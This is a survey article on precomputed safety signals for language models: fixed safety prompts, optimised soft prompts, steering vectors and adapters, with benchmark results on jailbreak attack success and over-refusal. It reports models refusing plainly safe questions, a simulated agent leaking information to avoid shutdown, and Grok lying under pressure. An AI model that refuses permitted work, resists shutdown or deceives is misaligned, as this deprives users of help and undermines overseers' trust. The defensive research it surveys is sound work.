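# Precomputed safety signals in language models: fixed safety prompts and steering vectors

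## What a precomputed safety signal is and how it is tested

A precomputed safety signal is a piece of text, a string of tokens or a vector that a developer prepares in advance and adds to a language model at run time to make it behave more safely. A language model is a program that continues text, so given a conversation, it writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. Companies train their chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, but the trained models sometimes refuse ordinary requests and answer harmful ones. Developers can add a safety signal after this training is finished. The familiar kind is a safety prompt, a few sentences at the top of the conversation that tell the model to refuse dangerous requests. Self-Reminder, a method from 2023, is an early example. A steering vector serves a similar purpose, but it is a list of numbers added to the model's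 internal state.

### One request, from text to answer

A user might ask a model how to kill a Python process. The word "kill" sounds alarming, but the question is harmless because killing a process means stopping a running program. The software around the model first puts the question into a chat template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends and where the answer should start. If the operator has written a system prompt, the software puts that text before the question. It then splits everything into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers from a table the model learned in training.

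The embeddings now pass through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has an activation, again a list of numbers, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions. If xᵢ is the activation of token i when the layer begins, then

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

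Attn stands for attention, the step in which a token draws on the tokens before it. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the running total, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

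Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the activation at any depth is a sum. At the input of layer l, counting from zero, this sum has 2l + 1 terms: the embedding, plus one attention output and one MLP output for each earlier layer (*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, 2026). Steering is possible because another vector can be added to the sum without changing the rest of the model. Tokens exchange information only through attention, so a safety prompt at the start of the conversation can affect the answer only to the extent that later tokens attend to it, directly or through tokens in between.

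### Four places to add a signal

A safety signal can be given to the model as **text**. The operator can write a safety prompt, or a search program can find a string of tokens that works better than a person's wording but may look like gibberish. Both are tokenised like any other text, so even a customer who uses the model over the internet, without access to its internals, can use this method.

The signal can enter at the **input embeddings**. Instead of looking up words in the embedding table, the developer supplies lists of numbers that an optimiser has tuned directly. These lists, called a soft prompt, take the place of words in the input but don't correspond to actual words, so nobody can read them.

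It can enter at the **activations**. In the notation of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the operator replaces the activation x of a token with

x′ = x + αr

where r is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, sets how much of it to add. For safety, r is often the refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activation on harmful requests and on harmless ones.

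The last place is the **weights**, the numbers inside Attn and MLP that training sets. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) keep a weight matrix W fixed and add a small correction, giving W + αΔW, where ΔW is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a correction of the size they trained (rank 4) needs about 33,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the original. An operator can prepare this kind of adapter in advance, turn it up or down, and remove it, much like a steering vector, and they test the two side by side. The adapter does stretch the definition, since it is neither text nor a vector.

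These routes are less separate than they look. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, follow a single safety instruction into one layer and compare the activation that reaches the MLP with the instruction present, A_safe, and with the instruction deleted, A_clean. The difference δ = A_safe − A_clean is everything the sentence has done to that token by that point. Now let W be the first weight matrix of the MLP and change it by

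ΔW = W δ A_cleanᵀ / ‖A_clean‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A_clean cancels the denominator and leaves Wδ, so (W + ΔW) A_clean equals W A_safe. The altered matrix therefore gives the same output without the sentence as the original matrix gives with it. Other parts of the layer also need small corrections, which differ between model families. The same instruction can thus be expressed as words, a shift in activations or an edit to the weights. In some experiments, Dherin and colleagues also treat it as a set of embeddings to optimise.

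The same algebra shows what is fixed in each method. The words of a safety prompt are identical for every user, but the shift δ they produce depends on the token at which it is measured, and so on the request. For example, the same prompt produces different shifts for a question about a Python process and a question about a poison. A plain steering vector adds the same term αr every time, and the variation comes later, when the remaining layers process the sum. In gated steering, the developer fixes the vector and a rule in advance, and the rule sets the strength from the current activation, sometimes at zero. All three methods count as precomputed because nobody has to prepare anything new when a request arrives.

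### Why operators use them

The main alternative is safety training, which can alter any of a model's billions of weights. It changes the model more deeply than a precomputed signal does, but it takes more computation. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, to withstand automated attacks, and the run took 16 hours on a machine with eight A100 processors. A safety prompt takes only the time needed to write it, plus a little extra computation on each request.

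Another option is a classifier, a separate program that reads the request or the answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. A classifier leaves the main model untouched, but it can usually only end the exchange. Lowet and Kurzeja make this their main argument for adjustable signals, since an operator could raise α for a suspicious session without affecting other users. The argument is fair, but a signal acts only through the main model, so a prompt that confuses the model may also defeat the signal, whereas a classifier assesses the text separately. Classifiers can also fail, because a model that has already begun to comply with a harmful request can help the user disguise its output. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a reason to combine filters with defences inside the model.

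Operators can also remove a signal, as Meta did with the default safety prompt it released with its Llama 2 chat model. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *XSTest* that, with this prompt, the 70-billion-parameter version fully refused 38% of a set of plainly safe questions, such as where to buy a can of coke. After this and other criticism, Meta dropped the prompt, and full refusals fell to 14% without any retraining. The remaining refusals came from the model itself, so editing the prompt could not remove them.

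### Two error rates

Researchers score a safety signal on two kinds of mistake. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues define it for N test prompts x₁ to x_N, all aimed at the same harmful behaviour y, as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and c is a grader that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, count a refusal as excessive whenever "a safe and plausible answer is possible".

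Attack success rate and over-refusal rate mean little separately. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%, and a model that answers everything has the reverse. Real models come close to both extremes. An early Mistral chat model without a safety prompt fully refused only 0.8% of the safe questions that Röttger and colleagues asked, but it also complied with even their most unsafe ones. In *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a small Llama 2 model held several attacks to success rates between 0% and 3% but refused more than 60% of benign requests. Cui and colleagues compared 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting harmful prompts and rejecting safe ones, which suggests that much of the apparent safety in such results is a general tendency to refuse.

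A safety prompt can move a model along this same line. Dherin and colleagues measured Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, with and without a one-sentence instruction:

| | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 26.53% | 11.59% |
| With safety prompt | 13.81% | 19.59% |

The sentence roughly halved the harmful answers, but the model also refused eight more harmless requests in every hundred. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the use. A signal that reduces both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests is an improvement, but if it reduces one and increases the other, it may have done nothing that more cautious wording would not.

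### The benchmarks and the graders

Papers on this topic often use four public test sets. One of them, HarmBench, contains 510 harmful behaviours: 200 ordinary requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a supporting document and 110 that come with an image. Developers may not tune on the 410 behaviours reserved for final testing.

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. It pairs each behaviour with a benign request on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with one about businesses that have misused donations.

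XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe questions. It has 250 safe questions worded like dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing safe ones, so that a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. By 2024 the test had become easy for good models, and Cui and colleagues note that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of the safe questions.

OR-Bench is a larger replacement for earlier benchmarks. A language model rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones, and other models filtered the results, leaving 80,000 safe prompts. About 1,000 of these form a hard subset that several leading models refuse. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts to detect models that accept everything.

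Another language model usually grades the answers, because reading tens of thousands by hand is impractical. The grader receives the request, the answer and a set of criteria, and returns a label. Chao and colleagues tested six graders on 300 examples that three experts had labelled. Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts' majority 90.7% of the time, GPT-4 90.3%, and a simple search for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" 56.0%. The phrase search mislabelled many harmless answers as successful attacks. It works much better for the narrower task of detecting refusals. On OR-Bench samples from two models, its results differed from GPT-4's by only 2.4% and 1.2%.

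Even a grader with 90% agreement can greatly overstate the rate of harmful answers when they are rare. The best grader in that comparison wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless answers and missed 5.5% of harmful ones. If a defended model gives 20 harmful answers in 1,000 and the same error rates hold, the grader finds about 19 of them and adds about 114 false alarms, so a true rate of 2% appears as 13%. The real distortion is probably smaller, because flat refusals are easier to grade than the mixed examples in that test, but differences of a point or two between defences are still doubtful. Dherin and colleagues draw five answers to each prompt and grade each answer five times by majority vote, which removes random noise but not any constant bias.

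Graders also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Under the HarmBench criteria, an attempt at the harmful task counts even if the resulting code would not run. Lowet and Kurzeja count an answer only if it is specific and convincing. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing the number of generated tokens could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under older phrase-matching graders. For these reasons, attack success rates from different papers are seldom comparable, and it is safer to compare the same model with and without a signal in one experiment.

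### From single requests to agents

The simplest test sends each harmful request once, in plain words. Recent models refuse many of these requests unaided, so a safety signal has little left to improve. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in the survey *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* that a defense should be judged by how much it improves on the model's own trained refusals. If the attack success rate is 4% without the defense and 3% with it, the defense has lowered the rate by only one percentage point.

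Harder tests use a jailbreak, a prompt or conversation designed to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. The attacker may send one ready-made jailbreak or try many. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defended model's answers and adjusts. Chao and colleagues point out that replaying old jailbreaks, written against an undefended model, gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. The choice of attack also matters a lot. In their results on Llama 2 with no added defence, three methods succeeded on 0%, 0% and 3% of the behaviours, while a fourth, which combined a hand-tuned template with random search, succeeded on 90%.

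In a multi-turn test, the attacker works towards the harmful request over several messages, each of which may seem harmless by itself. As the conversation grows, a safety prompt at the top gets further from the harmful request.

An agent is a model that takes actions through tools over many steps. Tests of agents need to grade these actions as well as the text, because an action can be harmful even when nothing in the text is objectionable. Lowet and Kurzeja, for example, gave models a simulated mailbox and an opportunity to leak embarrassing information, either to reach an assigned goal or to avoid being shut down. A grader that reads only the final message could miss the leak. Mia and colleagues found this gap in their experiments with defended agents, where the final response could pass as safe while the plan, stored memory or tool calls behind it remained unsafe.

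## Safety prompts written in plain language

Self-Reminder, from Xie and colleagues' *Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminders* (2023), places a few hand-written sentences before and after the user's message. Those before it instruct ChatGPT to act responsibly, avoid harmful or misleading content and answer the query accordingly, and those after it repeat the reminder. On a set of jailbreaks from that time, Self-Reminder reduced the attack success rate against ChatGPT from 67.21% to 19.34%. Llama 2's default safety prompt, which Meta later dropped, was longer and appeared only at the start of the conversation.

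Both prompts made up for gaps in the safety training of 2023. For newer models, the value of a prompt depends on how much safety it still adds and how many harmless requests it makes them refuse.

### One sentence on a small model

Dherin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 1B a sentence that is mostly about being helpful and honest. Its only instruction to refuse is in the last clause, "strictly refuse any requests that solicit dangerous, toxic, or unethical content". The sentence still lowered attack success from 26.53% to 13.81%, but it raised over-refusal from 11.59% to 19.59%.

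Suppose an operator receives 10,000 requests and 1% of them are harmful. Of the 100 harmful requests, about 27 get a harmful answer without the prompt and about 14 with it, so the prompt prevents about 13. Of the 9,900 harmless requests, the model refuses about 1,150 without the prompt and 1,940 with it, so the prompt adds about 790 refusals, or roughly 60 for every harmful answer it prevents. The number of added refusals would equal the number of harmful answers prevented only if about 39% of all requests were harmful.

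The prompt would cause fewer extra refusals in ordinary traffic. The test set grew out of the paired requests in JailbreakBench, so nearly all of its harmless requests resemble harmful ones. If only one harmless request in twenty did, and the prompt had no effect on the others, the extra refusals would drop from 790 to about 40. Before deciding whether to use the prompt, an operator would therefore need to know how often harmless requests in its own traffic resemble harmful ones. It would also need to know how bad the 13 harmful answers would have been, since a recipe for a weapon and a rude joke each count as one.

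Adding more safety text increased over-refusal more than it reduced attack success. In one run, Dherin and colleagues appended a second piece of hand-written safety text to the original sentence, as the starting point for an automatic search. Before the search made any changes, the added text lowered the attack success rate by another 3.75 percentage points and raised the over-refusal rate by another 5.96. It therefore removed about 0.6 points of attack success for each point of over-refusal, compared with about 1.6 for the original sentence. A prompt shifts the model's activations on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and making it longer does not make it more selective.

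### Self-Reminder on newer models

Gemma 3 1B is very small, and a safety prompt has less room to improve larger models. Mia and colleagues compared sixteen defences, including Self-Reminder, on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The table compares Self-Reminder with the undefended model and two other methods that add text. Goal Prioritization adds an instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness, and In-Context Defense (ICD) adds an example of a refusal. The first four columns come from XSTest. Accuracy is the share of all its questions, safe and unsafe, that the model handled correctly, and answer quality is the average of the relevance, quality and helpfulness scores on the safe questions. The last column is an average over nine kinds of jailbreak.

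| | Attack success, plain requests | Accuracy | Over-refusal | Answer quality | Attack success, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.51% | 94.43% | 8.00% | 76.00% | 34.00% |
| Self-Reminder | 2.01% | 86.86% | 22.00% | 75.27% | 6.44% |
| Goal Prioritization | 0.00% | 90.16% | 17.60% | 63.16% | 6.22% |
| ICD | 2.01% | 95.10% | 7.20% | 76.52% | 20.22% |

Self-Reminder barely reduced harmful answers to plain requests. Out of about 200 unsafe questions, the model answered four harmfully with the prompt and five without it. The prompt also raised the number of safe questions the model refused from 20 to 55 out of 250. Judging by this test alone, an operator would do better to leave the prompt out.

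Self-Reminder lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated search for fluent jailbreak text, from 76% to 20%. It also lowered the success rate of attacks that hide the request in a cipher from 40% to 0%. The benefit therefore comes from disguised requests, while the drawbacks affect ordinary ones, so a service that rarely meets a jailbreak would mostly see the drawbacks. All the jailbreak rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each jailbreak method was tested on 50 requests. The small gap between Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization would then be a single request out of 450.

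The wording also matters, and none of Self-Reminder, Goal Prioritization and ICD is best on every measure. Goal Prioritization led to fewer harmful answers and fewer refusals of safe questions than Self-Reminder, but its answers were much less useful. ICD caused no extra refusals, but AutoDAN attacks still succeeded against it 66% of the time.

The same prompt can also have very different side effects on different models. On Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before answering, Self-Reminder reduced attack success on plain requests from 3.67% to 1.01% and raised over-refusal only from 2.4% to 4.8%. Answer quality rose from 76.35% to 81.62%. Reasoning first may let a model check whether the reminder applies to the request, but the two models differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

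### What xAI reports about its own prompts

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, gives the same explanation for its results. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company describes two additions to the system prompt. One is a refusal policy, which tells Grok to decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm. The other is a warning about jailbreaks. xAI tested the model on thousands of harmful requests in six languages, first as plain questions and then with a jailbreak in the user's message or in the system message. Another model graded the answers.

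With both additions, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests. xAI writes that the policy led the model to refuse far more of them, and that the warning greatly reduced successful jailbreaks, because the model reasoned about the text before answering. But xAI published no rates for the model without the additions, so the card supports the claim that the prompt helped but doesn't show by how much. xAI also claims that the reasoning made refusals more precise, but gives no over-refusal rate.

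xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers a cheaper model that can run with or without reasoning. Its safety prompt comes before every conversation, and if a customer supplies a system message, xAI's software attaches it after the safety prompt. This card has one proper comparison with numbers, although it is about honesty and not refusal. On a test that pressures the model to state things it does not believe, Grok 4 Fast lied in 47% of cases. After xAI added a short instruction to answer truthfully, the rate fell to 21%. With reasoning switched off, the same instruction only reduced the rate from 63% to 54%. This fits the idea that a written instruction works better when the model has room to reason about it, at least for honesty. The refusal rates cannot test the idea, because they were close to zero in both modes.

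xAI reused its refusal test for later models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered, and the last column is for AgentHarm, a public set of malicious tasks for agents, without jailbreaks.

| Model and date of card | Plain requests | Jailbreak in user's message | Jailbreak in system message | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 14% |
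| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 7% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 30% |

The Grok 4.1 row, from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), is for the reasoning version. xAI says that it tested the "underlying model", which may mean that it tested without a prompt. The model had also changed, so the higher rate on plain requests cannot be attributed to the prompt's removal.

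By 2026 xAI was relying less openly on the prompt. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) attributes the low refusal-test rates to training and input filters, and does not mention a refusal policy in the system prompt. xAI trained the model on examples of reasoning about the policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests. The chat results are about as good as those of Grok 4, so training seems able to replace most of what the policy text did for chat. The agent results are worse, and the card does not separate the possible causes.

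The Grok 4.20 card also reports that system prompts encouraging misuse succeeded in 32% of cases in an automated audit, compared with 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the increase to the model's improved ability to follow system prompts. A model that follows safety prompts more closely will also follow harmful ones more closely, unless it has been trained to tell them apart. Developers therefore have good reason to put their own text first and train the model not to let later text override it, as xAI says it did with Grok 4 Fast.

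xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) again lists system prompts as a safeguard, alongside safety training and, on some products, filters. According to xAI, the prompts steer the model towards honesty, away from needless refusals and away from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The card's description of them does not mention the 2025 jailbreak warning. With the safeguards running together, Grok 4.6 complied with 0.93% of harmful requests, 0.04% of standard jailbreaks and 1.0% of long ones. On StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, its compliance rate was 3.9%, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5. None of these results isolates the effect of the prompts. xAI also ran the tests itself, wrote most of the test sets and had an interest in the outcome.

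### Before the request, after it, or inside the reasoning

The effect of a safety prompt depends on its position, because a language model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones. A prompt placed before the request can influence how the model processes every word of the request. A prompt placed after the request can't do this, but it is close to the answer and follows any jailbreak instructions. Self-Reminder uses both positions. Text at the very top takes less compute, because the operator can compute its activations once and reuse them for every user, but it can lose effect as the conversation gets longer.

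In reasoning models, a safety prompt can also be placed in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, study models that accept both images and text. They start from the finding that training for reasoning can weaken refusals. On Hades, a set of attacks that put harmful content in images, the reasoning model R1-Onevision had an attack success rate of 69.07%, compared with 19.13% for the model it was built from. Their method, SafeThink, inserts a short phrase into the reasoning when it starts to become unsafe.

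They prepared the phrase in advance. First they collected 500 attack examples and showed GPT-4 samples of unsafe reasoning from them. GPT-4 then suggested corrections of one to five tokens. To compare the suggestions, the researchers stopped the model partway through its reasoning, inserted a phrase s, and let the model write the next step k times. A separate safety model gave each attempt zᵢ a score R(zᵢ), and they calculated the share of attempts that reached a threshold τ:

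P(s) = (1/k) Σ 1[R(zᵢ) ≥ τ]

The bracket counts as 1 when the attempt passes and 0 when it fails. They also measured how much each phrase changed the model's probabilities for the next step, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A good phrase makes safe steps likely and changes little else. "Wait, think safely" did best. A pause alone was not enough, since the reasoning stayed below the threshold with phrases that didn't mention safety, such as "Wait, think again".

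When the model runs, the safety model scores each reasoning step. If the score is below the threshold, the software discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely", and has the model write the step again. The phrase is precomputed, but the decision to use it depends on the request, and the operator has to run a second model to make it.

Ghosal and colleagues tested six models on four sets of jailbreaks:

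| | Average attack success | Accuracy on a maths benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.01% | 63.51% |
| Fixed safety phrase at the start of reasoning | 31.75% | 60.86% |
| SafeThink | 5.30% | 63.46% |

The researchers graded strictly, counting an attack as successful if any of three answers, or the reasoning behind it, was harmful. Attack success fell almost as far when they allowed insertions only in the first one to three steps. Checking and rewriting added about 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to each request.

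The safety phrase has an effect beyond that of discarding unsafe steps. When the researchers left out the phrase, sampled up to 20 versions of the next step, and kept the safest, the result still fell short of the threshold. With the phrase, two samples were enough to reach it. The timing of the phrase also seems to matter a lot. As the middle row of the table shows, a safety phrase that always opens the reasoning, before anything has gone wrong, prevented far fewer attacks and reduced accuracy somewhat.

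Results will probably be weaker elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the 500 examples used to choose the phrase came from the same four benchmarks as the tests, so the phrase suits those attacks, and an attacker who knew about it could look for a way round it. Second, the accuracy figure is a poor guide to over-refusal, because questions about graphs and geometry seldom sound dangerous and the safety model would be unlikely to interrupt them. A set like XSTest would be a harder test of over-refusal.

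### A new report for each request

A fixed phrase carries no information about the request. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead generates new safety text each time. A separate model first labels the request safe, unsafe or controversial and lists its risk categories. If the label is unsafe, the system refuses without passing the request to the main model. Otherwise it puts a short report of the label and categories in front of the request. A slower version replaces the single reading with an agent that can extract names, search for known jailbreak patterns and call other classifiers before it writes a longer report.

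This method produces the text it inserts only after the request arrives, so it is not a precomputed signal, but it helps show how much protection a fixed prompt gives up by not adapting to the request. On DRA, an attack that disguises a harmful request and has the model reassemble it, the quick version reduced attack success against a Qwen reasoning model from 98% to 67%, and the agent version reduced it to 1%. An attack that builds up a story over several turns was harder to stop. Its success rate fell from 100% to 69% with the quick version and 54% with the agent version. Reading the request more carefully clearly helps, but it requires extra model calls on every message.

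These results do not show how much the report contributes. The system blocks every request that it judges unsafe, so some of the improvement, perhaps most of it, comes from an ordinary filter. The attack success rate is also a loose measure in this experiment, because Xu and colleagues calculate it from signs of refusal in the answer. For one attack, 82% of attempts against the undefended Qwen model counted as successes because the answers were not recognized as refusals, yet the average harmfulness score was 1.00, the lowest possible. The result on DRA is more convincing, because the harmfulness score also fell, from 3.18 to 1.00 with the agent version.

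### Changing a prompt after release

A fixed prompt cannot adapt to a request, but an operator can replace it without retraining the model, so new wording can reach every new conversation within hours. xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in 2025, with mixed results.

According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to the system prompt in late August and published them later. Another change was a response to Grok 4's behavior in July, when it searched for Elon Musk's posts if users asked for its opinion. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the lines xAI added, which told the model to avoid searching for information about its own identity and preferences and not to trust outside sources about them. xAI then extended the wording to cover cases where a user asks for such a search.

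VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* describes an earlier edit to Grok 3's system prompt that told the model to avoid sources unflattering to Musk and Donald Trump. The edit took no more effort than adding a safety rule, and it used the same part of the prompt.

Safety test results can also become outdated because prompts are easy to edit. The rates in a model card apply to the wording the developer tested, and a later edit can change them even if the model stays the same. xAI publishes the system prompts of its consumer products, which lets outsiders notice some edits. But Willison also passed on a user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version at the time, would not reveal its prompt.

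## Safety prompts found by optimisation

A hand-written safety prompt usually makes a model refuse more requests of every kind. To find out why, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of eight chat models in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They considered two explanations. The model might fail to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the prompt helps it do so. Or the model might already recognise harmful requests but answer them anyway, and the prompt makes it more likely to refuse.

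To decide between these, they wrote 100 pairs of how-to questions that share a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They compared the activations at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to answer. The activations for harmful and harmless questions were in different regions even without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both groups in a similar direction, towards the region where the model refuses, and did not noticeably widen the gap between them.

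Llama 2's default safety prompt reduced Orca 2's compliance with harmful questions from 54% to 2%, but Orca 2 also began refusing 4% of the harmless ones. Llama 2 itself answered none of the harmful questions even without the prompt, so the prompt only raised its refusals of harmless questions, from 4% to 21%.

### Pushing the two groups apart

If the model can already tell the groups apart, a better prompt could push them in opposite directions. Zheng and colleagues built directed representation optimisation (DRO) to do this. It adjusts the embeddings of a hand-written prompt as a soft prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed.

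DRO first needs a measure of refusal. The researchers collected activations for their 200 questions, with no prompt and with each of three hand-written ones, and kept the four directions in which these activations varied most. Within those four dimensions they fitted a score f(x) that rises with the model's probability of refusing. If x₀ is a request's activation under the original prompt and x its activation under the adjusted one, the main part of the loss is

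−log σ(f(x) − f(x₀)) for a harmful request

−log σ(f(x₀) − f(x)) for a harmless request

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both losses start at about 0.69, because x and x₀ are the same before training. They fall as the refusal score rises for harmful requests and drops for harmless ones. A similar loss helps keep the two groups distinguishable, and a penalty discourages movement outside the four chosen directions. The penalty turned out to matter a lot for ordinary use. Without it, the models' average win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 63.5% to 52.6%.

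The table gives the average share of harmful requests that the eight models answered. MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench are public sets of harmful requests, and the last row is for AdvBench requests with jailbreak text added.

| | No prompt | Llama 2 default prompt | Same prompt after DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 46.9% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| AdvBench | 49.4% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| AdvBench with jailbreaks | 54.1% | 13.3% | 3.1% |

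DRO also cut refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. Training the same embeddings in the usual way, to reproduce example answers, left a higher rate of harmful answers on both sets (5.0% and 6.8%) and made the models less helpful.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. All eight models had 7 billion parameters and dated from around 2023, and several answered more than three quarters of plain harmful requests without a safety prompt. The harmless questions, such as one about recycling, were also easy to recognise as harmless. The jailbreak text came from an attack on Llama 2, so no attacker had adapted it to the new prompts.

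Zheng and colleagues tried to read the 24 optimised prompts by replacing each learned embedding with the nearest word in the vocabulary. For 18 of them, this gave back exactly the original text, so shifts too small to change any word had been enough to change what the prompt did.

### The Safety Operator

DRO relies on a fitted refusal score, so the quality of the data used to fit the score limits how well DRO works. For example, when Zheng and colleagues used commands as the harmful examples and questions as the harmless ones, the optimised prompts made the models less helpful, probably because the score reflected the difference in format. To avoid fitting, Dherin and colleagues derived a measure from the equivalence between a prompt and an edit to the weights.

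Let A be the activation that enters a layer's MLP without the safety prompt, A′ the activation with it, and δ = A′ − A. The equivalent edit to the weight matrix W is ΔW = WδAᵀ/‖A‖², and taking out the factor W gives

W + ΔW = W(I + δAᵀ/‖A‖²)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The expression in brackets is the Safety Operator, S. Multiplying S by A gives A′, the activation with the prompt.

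Any vector at right angles to A passes through S unchanged, because its product with Aᵀ is zero. For δ itself,

Sδ = δ + δ(A·δ)/‖A‖² = λδ, with λ = 1 + A·δ/‖A‖² = A′·A/‖A‖²

So S multiplies δ by λ, which makes λ an eigenvalue of S. The other eigenvalues are all 1. Dherin and colleagues use λ to measure how strongly the prompt acts on a request. This factor also equals (‖A′‖/‖A‖) cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two activations.

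λ does not measure movement at right angles to A. For example, if A = (2, 0), then ‖A‖² = 4. If the prompt moves the activation to A′ = (2.2, 0.6), then A′·A = 4.4 and λ = 1.1. If it moves the activation to A′ = (2, 1) instead, then A′·A = 4 and λ = 1, which is supposed to mean the prompt has no effect, even though the activation has moved by a full unit, further than in the first case.

Dherin and colleagues reply that this hardly arises in practice, because A and A′ stay nearly aligned. They report a cosine above 0.9 and say that their searches stayed close to 1 without any term in the loss to keep them there. How good a reply this is depends on how close. They prove that

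‖S − I‖² = (λ − 1)² + λ² tan² θ

so when λ = 1 the operator still differs from the identity by tan θ. At a cosine of 0.99 that is about 0.14, but at 0.9 it is 0.48. The awkward case A′ = (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.894, only just outside the stated range. Adding tan² θ to the loss would close the gap, as they themselves suggest.

A second reservation is that λ measures only how much the prompt lengthens the activation along its original direction. The formula has no term for refusal, so experiments are needed to test whether a larger λ produces more refusals.

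### A loss with one dial

The training loss rewards a large λ on harmful requests and penalises any departure from 1 on harmless ones:

L = average of (−λ²) over harmful requests + ρ × average of (1 − λ²)² over harmless requests

The weight ρ sets how much the harmless requests count. Suppose a change to the prompt raised λ from 1 to 1.1 on every request. The harmful part of the loss would improve by 0.21 and the harmless part would worsen by 0.044ρ, so the change would improve the total loss only if ρ were below about 5. With a larger ρ, the optimiser has to find changes that affect harmful requests more than harmless ones.

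Dherin and colleagues minimised this loss for Gemma 3 1B in four ways, each time starting from their one-sentence instruction:

- The soft prompt search adjusts the embeddings of all 38 tokens in the sentence.
- The soft suffix search leaves the sentence alone and tunes ten extra embeddings after it.
- The free token search adds ten ordinary vocabulary tokens instead. It begins with ten exclamation marks and swaps one token at a time, keeping a swap if the loss falls.
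- The readable token search works in the same way on a 26-token sentence, but it also penalises words that the model finds unlikely in context.

Even the more readable results are not fluent. For example, the winning suffix begins "Do not respond to a request that involves I'm sorry to learn about".

The data were the 100 pairs of requests in JailbreakBench and 200 more pairs written by another language model. These were split equally into sets for training, choosing among candidates and the final test. Each search ran with 16 values of ρ from 0 to 5,000, and changing ρ worked roughly as intended. With ρ at 5 or below, the searches drove attack success under 2% but over-refusal above 50%. At 1,000 or above, the results stayed near those of the original sentence. So a larger λ seems to go with more refusals, at least for prompts that begin as safety instructions.

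### Results on the test set

The useful prompts lie between these extremes. The table shows how many candidates improved both error rates on the selection data, how many still did so on the test data, and the change for a leading candidate from each search. Changes are in percentage points from the original sentence, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The original sentence had an attack success rate of 13.81% and an over-refusal rate of 19.59%. The last row is a rerun of DRO on the same model and data, with its own version of ρ.

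| Search | Improved both, selection | Improved both, test | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 11 | 10 | −3.86 [−6.73, −0.99] | −4.04 [−6.98, −1.10] |
| Soft suffix | 0 | 0 | −4.68 [−6.97, −2.38] | +1.33 [−2.24, +4.90] |
| Free tokens | 11 | 10 | −2.81 [−4.33, −1.29] | −3.59 [−6.23, −0.94] |
| Readable tokens | 65 | 31 | −2.96 [−4.30, −1.62] | −0.82 [−9.58, +7.94] |
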